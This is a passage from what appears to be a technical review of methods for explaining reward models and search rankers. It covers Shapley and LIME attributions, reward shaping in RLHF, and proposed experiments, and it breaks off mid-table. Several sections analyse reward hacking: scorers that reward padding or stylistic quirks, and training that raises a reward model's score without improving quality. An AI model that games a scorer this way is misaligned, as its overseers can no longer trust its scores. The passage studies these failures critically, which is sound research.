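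The explainer's earlier training may have made the discovery easier. About a fifth of its examples came from datasets of reward hacking patterns, including the rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues made to test for verbosity and other known biases, so it had already been trained on padding. The experiment shows that mechanisms can guide the correction of a scorer, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds quirks nobody has described before. The triple-space quirk that Wang and colleagues found in their search is a better candidate for a new discovery.

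### Language models as rewriters and judges

All of these experiments depend on how well language models edit, and the results vary with the model used. For example, Wang and colleagues tested whether the scorer rewards long, multi-sentence bullet points in answers about TikTok ideas. When GPT-5 mini made the rewrites, this feature appeared to raise the score by 6.4 points, compared with 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 mini was also the only rewriter during the search, so the search may have favoured features that this model happens to add in a way that raises the score. Failed edits may also explain some of the difference, since a check found the feature in only 77% of the rewrites, compared with over 95% for most other candidates.

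Wang and colleagues sensibly required at least two of their three rewriters to show an effect, which eliminated the bullet points. This safeguard doesn't help against habits that all three share. If every rewriter also fixes typos, they will agree on the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues use the original response as the version without the feature, the comparison that failed in Reber and colleagues' typo experiment. The study by He and colleagues also compares originals with single rewrites, and it uses GPT-5 mini for all its test edits. Researchers could combine the two safeguards by rewriting twice with several rewriters.

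Most checks on the quality of the rewrites also come from language models. He and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini grade the edits for 50 pairs from 1 to 10 on how minimal and on target they were, and every average was above 9. However, GPT-5 mini was grading its own edits, and GPT-4.1 mini comes from the same company. Wang and colleagues also got grades of mostly 9 or 10 for rewriters whose effects on individual responses had a correlation of only about 0.5. An edit can therefore look minimal to a judge and still change something else that affects the score.

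Using a language model to decide whether a feature is good raises a different problem. Wang and colleagues look for features on which Skywork-V2-8B and Claude disagree, so their method cannot find a bias that both models share. A disagreement also does not show which model is right. One of the ten confirmed biases is toward suggesting that people who ask about conspiracy theories talk to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Claude preferred the answer without this suggestion about four times in five. Some readers would find the suggestion condescending, but others might be glad of it. Wang and colleagues print sample pairs so that readers can judge, but they did not run a study with human raters.

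He and colleagues do use human preferences, keeping only mechanisms from pairs where the scorer and people disagreed, but those preferences are about whole responses. If people chose a short, correct answer over a long, polished, incorrect one, the polish would count as a potential bias even if readers liked it. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge the rewrites directly, one feature at a time.

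## Laboratory tests of explanations of ranking models

A reward model gives each response a number, so an experimenter can change the response and measure how much the number changes. A ranking model's output is an order, and a feature can add a lot to every document's score without changing that order. If every page in the results contains the word "yoga", the word helps explain why each page scored well but not why one page ranked above another. An explanation method therefore has to reduce the order to a number before it can assign weights to features, and the main methods differ largely in the number they use.

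### Turning an order into a number

LIRME and EXS explain one document at a time. Both are versions of LIME, and Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, set out how they differ. LIRME fits its surrogate directly to the ranker's scores for the altered copies. Besides the relevant-or-irrelevant labels described earlier, EXS can use the target

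$$y = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{S_{\max}}$$

where $S$ is the copy's score and $S_{\max}$ is the score of the top document for the query. The target is the fraction by which the copy falls short of the leader, so a feature that helps the document gets a negative weight. EXS brings one competitor into the explanation and leaves out the rest.

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) fits a single surrogate model to the whole list. It changes word frequencies in the query and documents, ranks the altered documents again, and looks for weights that reproduce the new orders. Standard measures of rank agreement jump when two documents swap places, so they don't provide a useful gradient for fitting. Rank-LIME uses smooth substitutes instead. ListNet compares the probabilities that each document comes first, RankNet compares pairs of documents, and ApproxNDCG and NeuralNDCG approximate NDCG, a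 common measure of ranking quality that gives the most credit for relevant documents near the top.

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, keep the Shapley formula and change what it divides up. They hide a set of features in every document at once and run the ranker again. The value of the features left visible is Kendall's $\tau$ between the new order and the original one:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

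Kendall's $\tau$, a list-level value function, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The user can choose other value functions, such as a version of $\tau$ that covers only pairs involving the top few documents, or the distance that one document moves.

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024; conference version 2025) uses NDCG as the value function and usually takes the ranker's own scores as the relevance labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that Shapley weights are the only ones that satisfy four axioms for any measure of this type, and they report that EXS, Rank-LIME and RankingSHAP satisfy none of them. Heuss and colleagues, however, say that RankingSHAP inherits the axioms from SHAP. The two groups seem to disagree about which number the weights should add up to, and the axioms can't settle that.

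### Three pages about yoga

Suppose a ranker gives a page 4 points for containing "yoga", 2 for "chair" and 1 for "poses".

| Page | "yoga" | "chair" | "poses" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair guide | yes | yes | no | 6 |
| Pose list | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| Yoga history | yes | no | no | 4 |

With enough samples and no penalty on the weights, LIRME would assign weights of 4 to "yoga" and 2 to "chair" in the chair guide. EXS would assign −0.67 and −0.33, which are the same weights divided by the top score, with the sign reversed. Both methods treat "yoga" as the most important word on the page.

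RankingSHAP needs the order that results from each set of visible words. Counting a tied pair as zero, the values are:

| Visible words | Scores, in the original order | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| "chair" | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| "poses" | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| "chair" and "poses" | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |

Making "yoga" visible as well adds 4 to every score and changes no value in the table, so its weight is 0. The weight of "chair" is 0.83, the average of 0.67 (when it is made visible before "poses") and 1 (when it is made visible after). The weight of "poses", calculated the same way, is 0.17.

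If the owner of the chair guide deletes "yoga", the page drops from 6 points to 2 and from first place to last, even though RankingSHAP gives the word a weight of zero. RankingSHAP removes the word from all three pages at once, but the owner can edit only one. The owner could predict the fall from LIRME's weight of 4 and the competitors' scores.

Researchers usually test these explanations by adding up each document's weights, sorting the documents by their totals, and computing $\tau$ between that order and the original one. They call the result fidelity. Here the RankingSHAP totals are 0.83, 0.17 and 0, and the totals from the ranker's own word weights are 6, 5 and 4. Both reproduce the original order, so both have a fidelity of 1, and the test can't show which of them predicts what happens after an edit.

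When the value function is NDCG, the size of the weights depends on how the scores are scaled, even though rescaling them doesn't change how the ranker sorts. With the three scores as relevance labels and linear gains, reversing the order lowers NDCG only from 1 to 0.91. If the scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same reversal lowers it to 0.62.

### Agreement with the original order

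Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan tested Rank-LIME on 50 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of passages and real questions asked on Bing. The rankers were BM25, a classic formula based on matching query words, and two neural rankers built on the language models BERT and T5. Each explanation covered the top ten passages and used eight words. Because EXS explains single documents, they adapted it to explain lists in two ways, by averaging its weights over documents and by combining its explanations of why one document beats another, giving more weight to pairs further apart in the ranking.

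| Ranker | Random weights | EXS, averaged | EXS, weighted pairs | Rank-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| T5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

A fidelity of 0.47 means that the explanation orders nearly three quarters of the pairs correctly, compared with half by chance. BM25 was the easiest ranker to explain, presumably because it is closest to a sum over words.

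The RankSHAP experiments used 250 sampled queries and seven-word explanations. They added Robust04, a collection of news articles, and included a ranker built on Llama 2, a large language model from Meta. The table shows fidelity on MS MARCO.

| Ranker | Documents explained | EXS | Rank-LIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| | 100 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
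| BERT | 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| | 100 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

RankSHAP leads throughout, but the comparison somewhat favours it. Its competitor Rank-LIME used the NeuralNDCG loss and changed one word at a time, a setting that reached 0.41 for BERT in the original Rank-LIME tests, where the best setting reached 0.49. Some of the published figures also look wrong. RankSHAP's six results for BERT, which cover two measures and three list lengths, are identical to two decimal places on MS MARCO and Robust04, and so are its six results for T5. Rank-LIME's six results for T5 on MS MARCO also match those for Llama 2. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce such matches, so some rows are probably copying errors.

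Thirty people then saw sets of five short passages, with word weights shown as bar charts, and had to put the passages in order and guess the query. With random weights, their orders still had a $\tau$ of 0.23 with BERT's order, so they were relying partly on their own sense of the topic. The $\tau$ rose to 0.52 with RankingSHAP's weights and 0.56 with RankSHAP's. RankSHAP's score was 8% higher than RankingSHAP's and 19% higher than Rank-LIME's 0.47, though the paper describes the 19% as the gain over the strongest competitor.

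### Comparing weights with a known answer

When researchers know how a ranker works, they can check an explanation's weights against it. Heuss and colleagues wrote a ranker for job candidates that adds up skills, experience and grades. It cuts the score by 90% for candidates who don't meet the job's requirements, unless they graduated from a favoured university, and by 30% for graduates of a disfavoured one. They explained its rankings for five queries with three or four candidates each. When all the candidates met the requirements, ordinary SHAP, applied to one candidate at a time, still gave meeting them a high weight, while RankingSHAP gave it almost none. When the list included a strong candidate from the disfavoured university, only RankingSHAP gave the university more weight than in a typical query, which would help an auditor find the bias.

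For a larger test, they trained tree-based rankers on two datasets that represent each document as a list of numbers, such as BM25 scores for the title and the body. MQ2008 has 800 queries and 46 features, and MSLR-10k has 10,000 queries and 136 features. They estimated reference weights from 65,536 samples and measured how far each method misplaced the three most important features.

| Method | MQ2008 | MSLR-10k |
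|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 21.1 | 66.9 |
| SHAP, averaged over the top five documents | 2.7 | 24.1 |
| Rank-LIME, averaged over documents | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The reference weights are Shapley values of $\tau$, which are also what RankingSHAP estimates. The result shows that RankingSHAP gets close to these values with fewer samples, but it can't show that they are the right target.

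Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage took their reference from the ranking model itself, not from an explanation method. A decision tree scores a document by putting it through a series of tests, so the document's path shows which features were used. In their example, the tree's running value rises from 0.375 at the start to 0.606 after a test of a feature computed from the page's address, so that feature gets a credit of 0.231. A second version of the reference counts how often each feature appears on the path. They compared both versions with LIRME and EXS weights on 156 test queries from MQ2008, for a single decision tree and for LambdaMART, a widely used ranker that adds up many trees.

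The weights agreed poorly with the paths. For the single tree, the highest average rank correlation was about 0.30. For LambdaMART, all four averages were between 0.12 and 0.14, with standard deviations of about 0.15, so for many documents the correlation was around zero. EXS did slightly better on the single tree and LIRME slightly better on LambdaMART.

These correlations probably overstate the problem for the single tree. The tree is four levels deep, so any path uses at most four features. More than 40 others tie at zero, and the correlation penalises a surrogate for giving them even tiny weights. When scored only on whether the top five features were correct, EXS got 0.70 on the single tree, where chance is 0.5, but at most 0.60 on LambdaMART. The LambdaMART model was also a weak ranker, with three trees and a reported NDCG of 0.067 out of 1.

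In a single tree, an editor can use a document's path to see which features could affect its score. Changing one feature that isn't on the path leaves the score the same, and changing one that is on the path matters only if its value crosses the threshold in the test. A path feature with a large credit may therefore need a large change before the score changes.

### Simpler rankers and smaller sets of features

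Another approach replaces the ranker with one that people can read. *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data* (Singh and Anand, 2018) trained a ranker on 5,000 web queries, used it to label the results of up to 15,000 more, and trained a second, tree-based ranker on those labels. This copy used either all the features or only 24 that a person could easily understand, such as whether the query words appear in the document.

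With all the features and the largest training set, the $\tau$ between the copy's ranking and the original's was about 0.74, whether the original was trained on pairs of documents or on whole lists. With the 24 readable features, $\tau$ fell to between 0.43 and 0.44, and for the pair-trained original, agreement on the top ten was only 0.22. But human judges rated 56% of the documents in each ranker's top ten relevant, so a copy can be a useful ranker and still be a poor guide to what would move a page in the original.

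A single simple ranker may be too weak to explain a text ranking model, which draws on several kinds of relevance at once. *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers* (Lyu and Anand, 2023) therefore proposes combining several simple rankers.

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, keep the original ranker and search for a few features that are enough to preserve its order. They call a set of features more valid the closer the ranker comes to its original order, measured by $\tau$, when given only those features. They call the set more complete the more the order changes when those features are removed. Unlike a fidelity score, both measures require running the original ranker on altered inputs.

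Their search adds one feature at a time, favouring features that put pairs of documents in the right order when the features already chosen do not. On MQ2008, five features chosen this way for a pair-trained ranker had a validity of 0.62, compared with 0.38 for the five largest SHAP weights of the top document. For one query, the search found five features that reproduced the order perfectly, while the SHAP set had a validity of 0.27. An exhaustive search over sets of three features averaged 0.86, so the method was far from the best possible. On the larger Microsoft dataset, the method's best validity was 0.11, while the exhaustive search reached about 0.3.

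When Singh and colleagues removed the five chosen MQ2008 features, the ranker's order using the remaining 41 had a $\tau$ of 0.62 with the original. The remaining features explained the order as well as the chosen ones because many of the features measure nearly the same thing. For example, two scores for how well a page's body matches the query are highly correlated, and a valid set needs only one of them.

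Correlated features cause more trouble when a developer retrains the ranker. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are correlated, no ordering of their importance can be faithful to each trained model, the same for all of them, and decisive about every pair. Two training runs may put more weight on different members of a correlated pair, and no single ordering can match both. A site owner who plans edits from an explanation of the old model may therefore be relying on a feature that the new model has dropped. If both features come from the same text, though, rewriting that text changes both, so the edits may still work.

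### Would an edit move the document?

None of these experiments rewrote a document, ranked it again among unchanged competitors, and compared its new position with the explanation's prediction. The fidelity scores for Rank-LIME and RankSHAP, and Singh and Anand's comparisons, measure agreement with an existing ranking. The RankingSHAP and decision-path tests compare one set of weights with another. Singh and colleagues changed the inputs and reran the ranker, but they hid features from every document in the list.

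*Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, 2024) compared explanation methods designed for rankers with general-purpose ones. The ranking methods were consistently best on infidelity, which measures how well an explanation's weights predict changes in the model's output when its input changes. The general-purpose methods often did better on validity and completeness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds the same kind of conflict outside ranking, where different definitions of faithfulness put the same two explanations in opposite order. Infidelity is probably the most useful measure for someone planning an edit, who needs to know how changing the input will affect the output.

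*Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers* (Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2024) applied the same explanation method to rankers of different complexity and found that the more complex ones mostly had less consistent explanations. When the ranker is a language model, it can also be asked for its reasons. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) has a language model predict which products a customer will buy again and name the features that matter, then hides those features from several rankers to see whether they help predict purchases. This test can show that a feature is useful for prediction in general, but the language model may have relied on something else.

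A test useful to an editor would hide or change a feature in only one document and record that document's new position. RankingSHAP comes close because it can explain a single document's position, but it still applies the same mask to the whole list. The result would also depend on the competing documents. In the yoga example, adding "chair" raises the pose list from 5 points to 7 and moves it into first place. If the chair guide had scored 8, the same edit would have left the pose list in second place.

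## Experiments that steer outputs with explanations

At least two groups have compared explanation-guided and direct optimisation on the same task. Each trained language models on a reward model's score, once using the whole score and once using an explanation to divide it among the words.

### Turning token weights into rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model, the whole reward arrives at the last token. The learning algorithm must then work out which of the earlier tokens earned it. Koo and colleagues use SHAP and LIME to spread the reward over the answer, a technique known as reward shaping. Each answer goes through five steps:

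1. The language model writes an answer of $T$ tokens, and the reward model gives it a score $R$.
2. SHAP or LIME gives each token $t$ a weight $\phi_t$.
3. A softmax converts the weights into positive shares that add up to 1, $p_t = e^{\phi_t}/\sum_j e^{\phi_j}$.
4. Each token receives $w_1 p_t R$. The plain score, multiplied by $w_2 = 1 - w_1$, makes up the rest.
5. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the language model.

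In their toy example, the answer "I like apples" scores 2.1, and its three words have SHAP weights of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. The softmax turns these weights into shares of 21%, 29% and 50%, so with $w_1 = 1$ the words receive 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05 of the 2.1.

The softmax gives every word a positive share, including words that lowered the score. When the score is negative, the order can also reverse. If the example had scored −2.1, with weights of −0.32, −0.62 and −1.17, "I" would have lowered the score least but received the largest penalty, −0.97.

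Because the weights are noisy, Koo and colleagues search for the best mixture of SHAP weights, LIME weights, the reward model's own attention weights and the plain score. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how well each mixture should do and how uncertain that estimate is, then tries the mixture with the largest expected improvement. They run 25 trials of 80 training answers each, with the first five spread evenly over the possible mixtures. After each trial, the reward model scores the trained model's answers to validation prompts, and they use the average score to update the search. They then train a new model with the best mixture found.

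The validation score comes from the same reward model that supplies the rewards. The search therefore favours whatever use of the explanations raises that score fastest, whether or not the answers improve.

### What the scores and the judge showed

On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness, Koo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. On UltraFeedback, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The language model GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The win rate below is the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which it preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, after a correction for length. GPT-4 Turbo also graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, out of 10.

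| Reward used in training | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.20 |
| Plain score | 5.94 | 48.70 | 4.35 | 57.64 | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40 | 4.42 | 61.40 | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95 | 4.46 | 53.81 | 7.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36 | 4.46 | 59.20 | 7.28 |
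| SHAP, searched | 5.99 | 55.75 | 4.37 | 60.82 | 7.37 |
| LIME, searched | 6.26 | 57.62 | 4.37 | 56.73 | 7.59 |
| SHAP and attention, searched | 6.47 | 56.90 | 4.48 | 51.08 | 7.71 |
| LIME and attention, searched | 6.30 | 54.09 | 4.45 | 55.03 | 7.03 |
| SHAP and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.28 | 4.51 | 64.82 | 7.61 |
| All three, searched | 5.74 | 51.00 | 4.44 | 59.64 | 7.38 |

On UltraFeedback, SHAP alone raised the score from 4.35 to 4.46 while the win rate fell from 57.64% to 53.81%, which is gaming if the win rate measures true quality. But the same model had the highest MT-Bench grade in the table, 7.81 against 7.17 for the plain score, so the conclusion depends on the benchmark. On HH-RLHF, SHAP alone slightly lowered the score and raised the win rate by about five points. The searched mixture of SHAP and LIME beat the plain score on every measure.

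Across the ten trained models, the correlation between score and win rate is 0.56 on HH-RLHF and almost zero on UltraFeedback. But the UltraFeedback scores range from just 4.34 to 4.51, and on the Bradley-Terry scale a gap that size predicts that the higher-scoring output is preferred only about 54% of the time. Training this light probably doesn't optimise against the scorer hard enough for over-optimisation to show.

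The table reports neither error bars nor repeated training runs. AlpacaEval has about 800 prompts, so sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the difference between two win rates a standard error of up to 2.5 points. The 3.8-point fall for SHAP could easily be noise. The 7.2-point gain for SHAP and LIME combined is less likely to be, but it is the best of six searched mixtures, and a second training run might have given a different result. The mixture of all three explanations did worse than SHAP and LIME on every measure, even though the search could have matched that pair by giving the third explanation a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues accept that 25 trials may have been too few.

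Koo and colleagues also print four of their models' answers to a question about treating insomnia. The lowest-scoring answer (4.63) breaks off mid-sentence, but it is the only one that ranks the treatments, putting cognitive behavioural therapy ahead of medication. The answer that scored 8.63 is complete but wrongly lists the antidepressant doxepin as a Z-drug (a class of sleeping pills). The top answer (9.31) is a general list that names no drugs. The reward model may have been responding to completeness, which readers do care about, but its score did not reflect the medical error.

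### A comparison with repeated runs

In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the same two approaches with five random seeds for each. They divide an answer into tokens, phrases or sentences, calculate each unit's Shapley value by replacing other units with blank space, and give the model that value as a reward when it finishes the unit. Unlike the softmax shares, these rewards can be negative. In a film review that begins "While some scenes were initially disturbing to sit through", some of the opening words receive negative rewards, while "moving", near the end, receives +4.0.

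They also include a control that Koo and colleagues lack, which splits the score equally among all tokens. This shows whether the explanation matters or whether spreading the reward across tokens is enough. The scores below are from the reward model on test prompts.

| Task | Plain score | Equal split | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
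| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Following instructions (HH-RLHF) | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

The Shapley split did best on all three tasks, and the equal split did worse than the plain score on the instruction task, so the explanation's content evidently affects how fast the score rises. Some of the spreads are suspiciously small, since five independent reinforcement learning runs would rarely agree to two decimal places.

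Language models judged the outputs on two of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred summaries from the Shapley split over those from plain-score training 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the Shapley split's responses to instructions 56.3% of the time. Cao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that quality really improved.

Training with the explanation improved the summaries, but by much less than the reward model's scores suggest. If those scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 2.75 points predicts that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring summary about 94% of the time. The actual win rate was 61.2%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.46 points, about a sixth as large. On instructions, the reward model predicts a win rate of 59%, close to the actual 56.3%. These comparisons are rough because they use average scores, and the judge was another language model.

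Cao and colleagues did not report a win rate against the equal split, so it is unclear whether the explanation improved the outputs more than the equal split would have. They also argue that the improvements are genuine because the Shapley split reaches a higher score for the same KL divergence from the starting model. This shows that the Shapley split optimises the score efficiently, but neither the score nor the KL divergence measures quality.

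The computation is slow. With individual tokens as units, 1,000 training steps on the summary task took 48 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7 hours with phrases. The token version gained less score per hour than a method based on attention weights that needs less computation, while the phrase version gained more.

### Does the reshaped reward keep the same optimum?

Both groups claim that dividing the reward leaves the best possible policy (the model's way of choosing its next token) unchanged, citing a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The theorem applies when the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and the potential $\Phi$ depends only on the state. The extra rewards then cancel along the way, so they can't favour one route over another. For a text, the state is the prompt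 plus the tokens written so far, and $\gamma$ is 1.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the theorem to rewards divided by attention. Koo and colleagues extend it to every additive explanation, a family that includes SHAP and LIME. Their potential is a running total of the explanation's weights up to the current token:

$$\Phi(s) = w \sum_{i \le s} \phi_i$$

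The potential in Koo and colleagues' proof is not a function of the state, because SHAP and LIME calculate the weights from the finished answer. The same half-written answer can therefore have different potentials depending on how it ends. Chan and colleagues have the same problem because their potential contains the final score. They assume the model finishes the answer with its most probable next tokens, but then the potential changes whenever training changes the model. Koo and colleagues also use raw weights in their proof but softmax shares in their experiments.

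A simpler argument, which Cao and colleagues set out in an appendix, does cover the softmax. If the plain score arrives only once, at the end, the rewards for a whole answer add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_1 p_t R + w_2 R = (w_1 + w_2)R = R$$

Every answer earns the same total as before, so the same answer has the highest expected total. The softmax step, which the proof omits, makes the total match the score for LIME, whose raw weights need not add up to it. Raw SHAP weights add up to $R$ minus the base score of a blank answer, which Cao and colleagues set to zero. A real reward model might score blank answers of different lengths differently, and then the total would change too.

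The argument holds for any shares that add up to 1, including random ones. It therefore provides no evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The total reward depends on whether the plain score is added once or at every token. Koo and colleagues write that they broadcast the reward over the sequence, but it isn't clear from their formula whether the $w_2$ part goes to the last token or to all of them. If every token receives it, the total becomes $(w_1 + w_2T)R$, which grows with length. With $w_1 = 0.8$, which they chose by hand before the search, a 100-token answer that scores 5 would earn 104, and a 200-token answer that scores 4 would earn 163.

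Equal totals are also not enough for PPO, which credits each token with the rewards still to come. PPO can normally ignore earlier rewards because a token can't change them, but here it can, since they depend on the final score and on how many tokens share it.

Suppose a model has written 99 tokens. It can finish with the 100th token and score 5, or continue to 200 tokens and score 4. Assume equal shares and $w_1 = 0.8$, with the plain score given once at the end.

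| Choice at token 100 | Score | Total for the answer | Reward still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 5 | 5 | $0.8 \times 5 \times \frac{1}{100} + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.04$ |
| Continue to 200 | 4 | 4 | $0.8 \times 4 \times \frac{101}{200} + 0.2 \times 4 = 2.42$ |

The total score is higher if the model finishes, but PPO would push it to continue. Dividing the score can therefore reward length even when the scorer does not. The equal split's poor result on instructions is consistent with this distortion, though slow learning could also explain it. Comparing the lengths of the trained models' answers would be an easy test.

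In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) define the reward for an action as its average Shapley credit over all the runs in which the agent takes that action in that state. The reward then depends only on the state and the action, and they prove that using it doesn't change the best policy. They also replace an action with another that the policy might have taken, so they never have to score an incomplete sequence. They tested the method in small artificial environments, not on language models.

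When reshaping the reward leaves the optimum unchanged, that optimum still reflects the scorer's quirks. In the toy example, the correct but padded answer has the highest score however that score is divided among its words. A reshaped reward can then improve true quality only by changing the path training takes or where it stops. This fits Cao and colleagues' results on summaries, where plain training ended at 1.60 and Shapley training at 4.35. If the two share an optimum, plain training was still far from it. Approaching the same optimum faster helps while score and quality rise together, but past the hacking threshold it makes quality fall sooner.

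### Checking an explanation before acting on it

Explaining large models is also expensive because each explanation takes many queries. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs with LIME would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They instead explain a small, cheap model and, after two checks, use its explanations as proxies for the large model's.

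The first check happens once per task. Let $q_{\text{proxy}}$ and $q_{\text{oracle}}$ be the accuracy with which the cheap and the expensive explanation predict the large model's answers to altered inputs. For up to 50 inputs, the method computes

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\, q_{\text{oracle}}(x_i)$$

and accepts the small model if the average is above zero with 95% confidence. The second check happens for each input and requires the two models to give the same answer. If they differ, the method pays for an explanation of the large model.

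In tests with twelve language models, the task-level check was right about 99% of the time when it accepted a small model as a proxy, but it rejected up to a quarter of the suitable ones when the explanations came from LIME. Liu and colleagues report that the proxies kept over 90% of the fidelity and cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by 90.5% on average. They recompute the confidence interval after every new input and stop as soon as it is decisive. This makes errors more common than the nominal 5%, so the high measured precision is reassuring.

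The check on each input is limited because two models can agree on an input yet respond in opposite ways to every edit of it, as the toy scorer and its partner did at 300 words. Only the task-level check uses altered inputs, and it measures averages.

Liu and colleagues then used the proxies to shorten prompts. The prompts contained worked examples for GPT-4o to imitate, and the method removed those with the smallest SHAP weights for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, the share of examples removed was:

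| Method | Examples removed (%) |
|---|---|
| Random deletion | 45.9 |
| LLMLingua, an existing compression method | 50.3 |
| AttnComp, based on the small model's attention | 50.6 |
| Proxy explanations | 55.4 |
| Explanations of GPT-4o itself | 60.5 |

Nearly half of the examples were expendable, whichever ones the method removed. The explanations added roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

The other experiment added misleading examples to the prompts until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative weight. On a sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with explanations of GPT-4o, compared with 87.1% with random deletion. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy was 90.7%, 91.5% and 79.6%, respectively.

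These are improvements in true quality, because accuracy was measured against known correct answers. The explained model also did the task itself, so the result didn't depend on a learned scorer. With a reward model, a cheap stand-in could pass both checks and still reproduce the expensive scorer's quirks. It could also fail them often. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models with different training data depended on quite different attributes, so the similarity between language models that Liu and colleagues rely on may not extend to scorers.

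### Diagnostic text from the task

GEPA, an algorithm for improving prompts, gives the program that proposes edits a written diagnosis along with the score. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends it to code, images and other text. An evaluator returns a score and "side information", such as a compiler error, a list of failed tests or a picture of the result. A language model reads this for two or three examples at a time, works out what went wrong and proposes a revision. The search keeps every version that is best on at least one example or measure, even if its average score is low.

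They ran the search with and without the side information:

| Task | Measure | Score and side information | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for analysing facility support requests | Test score | 86.32 | 82.5 |
| Packing 26 circles into a square | Share of the best known result | 100% | 93.96% |
| Code for graphics processors, one problem at a time | Programs at least 10% faster than the standard version | 32.3% | 12.9% |
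| The same, ten problems together | Programs at least 10% faster | 40% | 0% |

The search was also faster with side information, reaching a validation score of 0.80 on the prompt task after about 100 trial runs, compared with about 600 without it. Some of the counts are small, since 32.3% of the 31 programming problems is ten programs and 12.9% is four.

Most of this text describes the task rather than the scorer's quirks. A compiler error identifies a real fault in the program, and fixing it makes the program better by any standard. The scores are also direct measurements, such as running time or the sum of the circles' radii, which leave little room for quirks. The results show that knowing why an output failed helps a search, but knowing why a reward model gave a low score may not help in the same way. A diagnosis from a learned judge could teach the proposer to raise the judge's score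 without improving the output.

Two of the experiments come closer to explaining a scorer. On the prompt task, the side information consisted of sub-scores for different aspects of the answer, which is a form of attribution. Both arms used the same metric in the final test, so we can't detect a quirk in that metric by comparing them.

In the other, a vision-language model scored separate aspects of computer-drawn images, and the search used those scores to improve the drawings. The average score for a pelican riding a bicycle rose from 0.33 to 0.73. Five people confirmed the gain, unanimously preferring the improved images for all four subjects. But Agrawal and colleagues compared the results with a single unassisted attempt. The experiment doesn't show whether best-of-n with the same scorer and the same number of attempts would have produced images that people liked as much, or whether the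 separate aspect scores contributed anything beyond their average.

### The missing comparison with best-of-n

None of these experiments compares explanation-guided selection with plain best-of-n, using people or a stronger scorer as the judge. The reinforcement learning studies come closest, but their explanations only divide up the score, whereas a careful editor would discount part of it.

A direct comparison could start with 16 candidate answers per prompt, generated once and shared by every method. On a separate set of prompts, people would look at explanations of the scorer and list the features that should not count, such as a confident style. The explanation-guided method would then choose the answer with the highest

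$$R(y) - \sum_{j \in D} \phi_j(y)$$

where $D$ is the list of discounted features and $\phi_j(y)$ is the credit that the explanation gives feature $j$ in answer $y$. The experiment would need several alternatives to show where any gain came from:

| Selection method | What a comparison with it would show |
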